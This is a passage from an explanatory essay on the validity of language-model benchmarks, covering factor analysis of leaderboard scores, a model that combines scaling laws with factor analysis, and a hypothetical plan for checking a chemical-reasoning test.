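Fewer than 10% of the articles in the review used complete real-world tasks, and nearly every article had at least one weakness. These weaknesses don't necessarily mean the benchmarks were bad, because the review recorded what articles reported and not whether the benchmarks worked, and a good test can be poorly justified. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

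Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability, prevent other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limitations of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination by keeping some items back, compare models with proper statistics, study the mistakes models make, and explain why the test supports their claims. An exam that pupils take without calculators, for example, isn't representative of arithmetic in general, because the examiner chooses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it won't show how well the model calculates with awkward numbers.

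They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They are less sure that it measures reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension, and they recommend measuring how much each skill contributes.

### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Outsiders can look for convergent and discriminant evidence themselves if they have many models' scores on many benchmarks. The usual method is *factor analysis*. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that psychologists developed it to separate what people's answers to different questions have in common from what is peculiar to each question. Here the models take the place of the people and the benchmarks take the place of the questions. For each model,

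$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is the list of its scores and $f$ is a shorter list of hidden quantities called *factors*. The table $L$ contains the *loadings*, which say how strongly each score depends on each factor, and $e$ is whatever the factors don't explain, such as trouble with the wording of one benchmark. Only the scores are known. A program looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between benchmarks, and a researcher then looks at which benchmarks load on a factor and gives it a name.

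Suppose two mathematics tests and two reading tests each have a loading of 0.9 on the ability they measure, and the two abilities are uncorrelated. Tests of the same ability will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and tests of different abilities at 0, so a factor analysis will find two factors. Now suppose that both abilities increase with model size, and each correlates with size at 0.8. If nothing else connects them, the abilities correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a mathematics test correlates with a reading test at 0.81 × 0.64, or 0.52. Because all four tests are now positively correlated, the analysis may find a large "general ability" factor that mostly reflects model size.

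Real leaderboards look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper interprets this as strong evidence for a general capability, but differences in model size could produce the same result. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) lists earlier studies in which the factors increased with model size, whether there was one factor or three.

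*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed single questions instead of whole benchmarks and named its three factors quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The questions most closely tied to these factors came largely from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively, so each factor might reflect either the ability it is named after or skill with one benchmark, including its flaws. For example, a model that is good at spotting HellaSwag's badly written endings would score highly on "procedural common sense".

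Kearns tries to remove the confusion with size by including it in the analysis. In his *structured capabilities model*, for a language model with $n$ parameters,

$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad z_i = \sum_k L_{ik} f_k + e_i.$$

The first equation works like a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. Each ability $f_k$ grows with size at its own rate $w_k$, and $u_k$ lets models of the same size differ. The second equation is ordinary factor analysis, except that it uses transformed scores. As models grow, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that starts near the guessing level and flattens near 100%. The transformation, up to a shift and rescaling for each task, is $\log\frac{b-c}{1-b}$, where $b$ is the score and $c$ is the score from guessing, and it straightens this curve.

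Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed the estimated effect of model size, so size explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

| Analysis | Largest factor's share of the common variance | Second largest |
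|---|---|---|
| Original scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was a stand-in for size. The table doesn't support this very well, because the dominant factor had already split in two when he transformed the scores, before he included size. Including size improved the two measures that balance fit against complexity, but it made the other measures of fit slightly worse.

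He also tested how well the estimated abilities predict results on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to work out how scores on the missing task depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error of Kearns's model, on the transformed scale, averaged 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. Kearns's model did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, and without that task the averages would have been 0.89 and 0.99.

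Each "unseen" task was therefore another part of the same benchmark, in the same multiple-choice format, and the method needed most models' scores on that task. Kearns acknowledges that he used only one benchmark and that his analysis can't show that the abilities cause the scores. Many models on such leaderboards are closely related, which is why Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 of them to 591. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so his sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Combining factor analysis with scaling laws is sensible, but these results don't yet show that it identifies abilities better than simpler methods do.

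### Checking a test of chemical reasoning

Suppose a team collects 1,000 chemistry reports published after the models' training data ended. It hides the outcome of each experiment and asks models to choose it from four options, much as BrainBench does with neuroscience. In one report, for example, chemists heat 1-bromobutane with sodium hydroxide in water, and the hidden outcome is an alcohol, 1-butanol. The team calls the score "chemical reasoning", meaning the ability to work out what will happen from the substances and conditions. Before running the models, the team should write down which results would be evidence that the score measures something else.

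The easiest check is to show the model the four options without the substances or conditions, so that it has nothing to reason from. If a model that scores 80% with the full report still scores 75%, the test probably does not measure what its name says. Scientists tend to publish experiments that worked, so a model might do well just by choosing the option that sounds like a success. The team could fix this by adding failed experiments from laboratory notebooks and rewriting the options.

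The team can also alter the items. Some changes, such as writing "caustic soda" for sodium hydroxide or listing the substances in another order, should not affect the answer. Replacing the bromine with fluorine should change it, because the bond between carbon and fluorine is much harder to break, so hardly any alcohol forms under the same conditions. If harmless rewording lowered the scores substantially, or if models kept choosing 1-butanol after the switch to fluorine, that would count against the claim. Chemists would have to confirm the new answers first, since a mistake in the answer key would look like a mistake in reasoning.

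Next, the team compares the scores with those from other chemistry tests, preferably in a different format, such as written explanations that chemists mark. Two multiple-choice tests might agree only because some models are better at multiple choice. If the scores correlate no more strongly with other chemistry tests than with, say, a history test, the test may not be measuring chemistry.

Even a high correlation could come from general skill at predicting text, which improves with size. The team can measure each model's loss on ordinary text without any chemistry, reverse its sign so that higher is better, and calculate how strongly the chemistry tests would correlate among models that predict ordinary text equally well. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two chemistry tests, and $r_{1t}$ and $r_{2t}$ are their correlations with text prediction, this *partial correlation* is

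$$r_{12\cdot t} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1t}\,r_{2t}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1t}^2)(1-r_{2t}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the chemistry tests correlate with each other at 0.75. If each correlates with general text prediction at 0.5, their partial correlation after controlling for text prediction is 0.67, so the tests share something besides it. If each correlates with text prediction at 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.10, which would count against the claim that the test measures chemical reasoning in particular. The models might still be able to reason about chemistry, because whatever makes a model better at predicting text may also make it better at chemistry.

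Some models may lead because they have practised similar items, so the team should also give every model the same practice and then test it on new reports. If a model's lead falls from 15 points to 1, the original lead was poor evidence of better reasoning. Practice may also teach some chemistry, so the team should check whether it improves anything besides the test score, as Cronbach and Meehl advise for coaching. If practice raises scores on hidden outcomes from 50% to 70% but leaves scores on other chemistry tests unchanged, the test is sensitive to something narrower than chemical reasoning.

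The most expensive check is whether the scores predict success in real work. The team could ask each model to choose the conditions for 50 reactions that nobody has tried, and have chemists carry them out without knowing which model chose what. If models with higher scores don't produce more successful reactions, or if the models' loss on ordinary text predicts success just as well, a laboratory has no reason to choose a model by this test. The team would need a good number of models, because with only ten, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and a useful test could easily appear to fail. Choosing good conditions also takes practical knowledge that the reports may not contain, so a clear failure in a large trial would weaken the case for using the scores in a laboratory more than it would weaken the claim that they measure reasoning.
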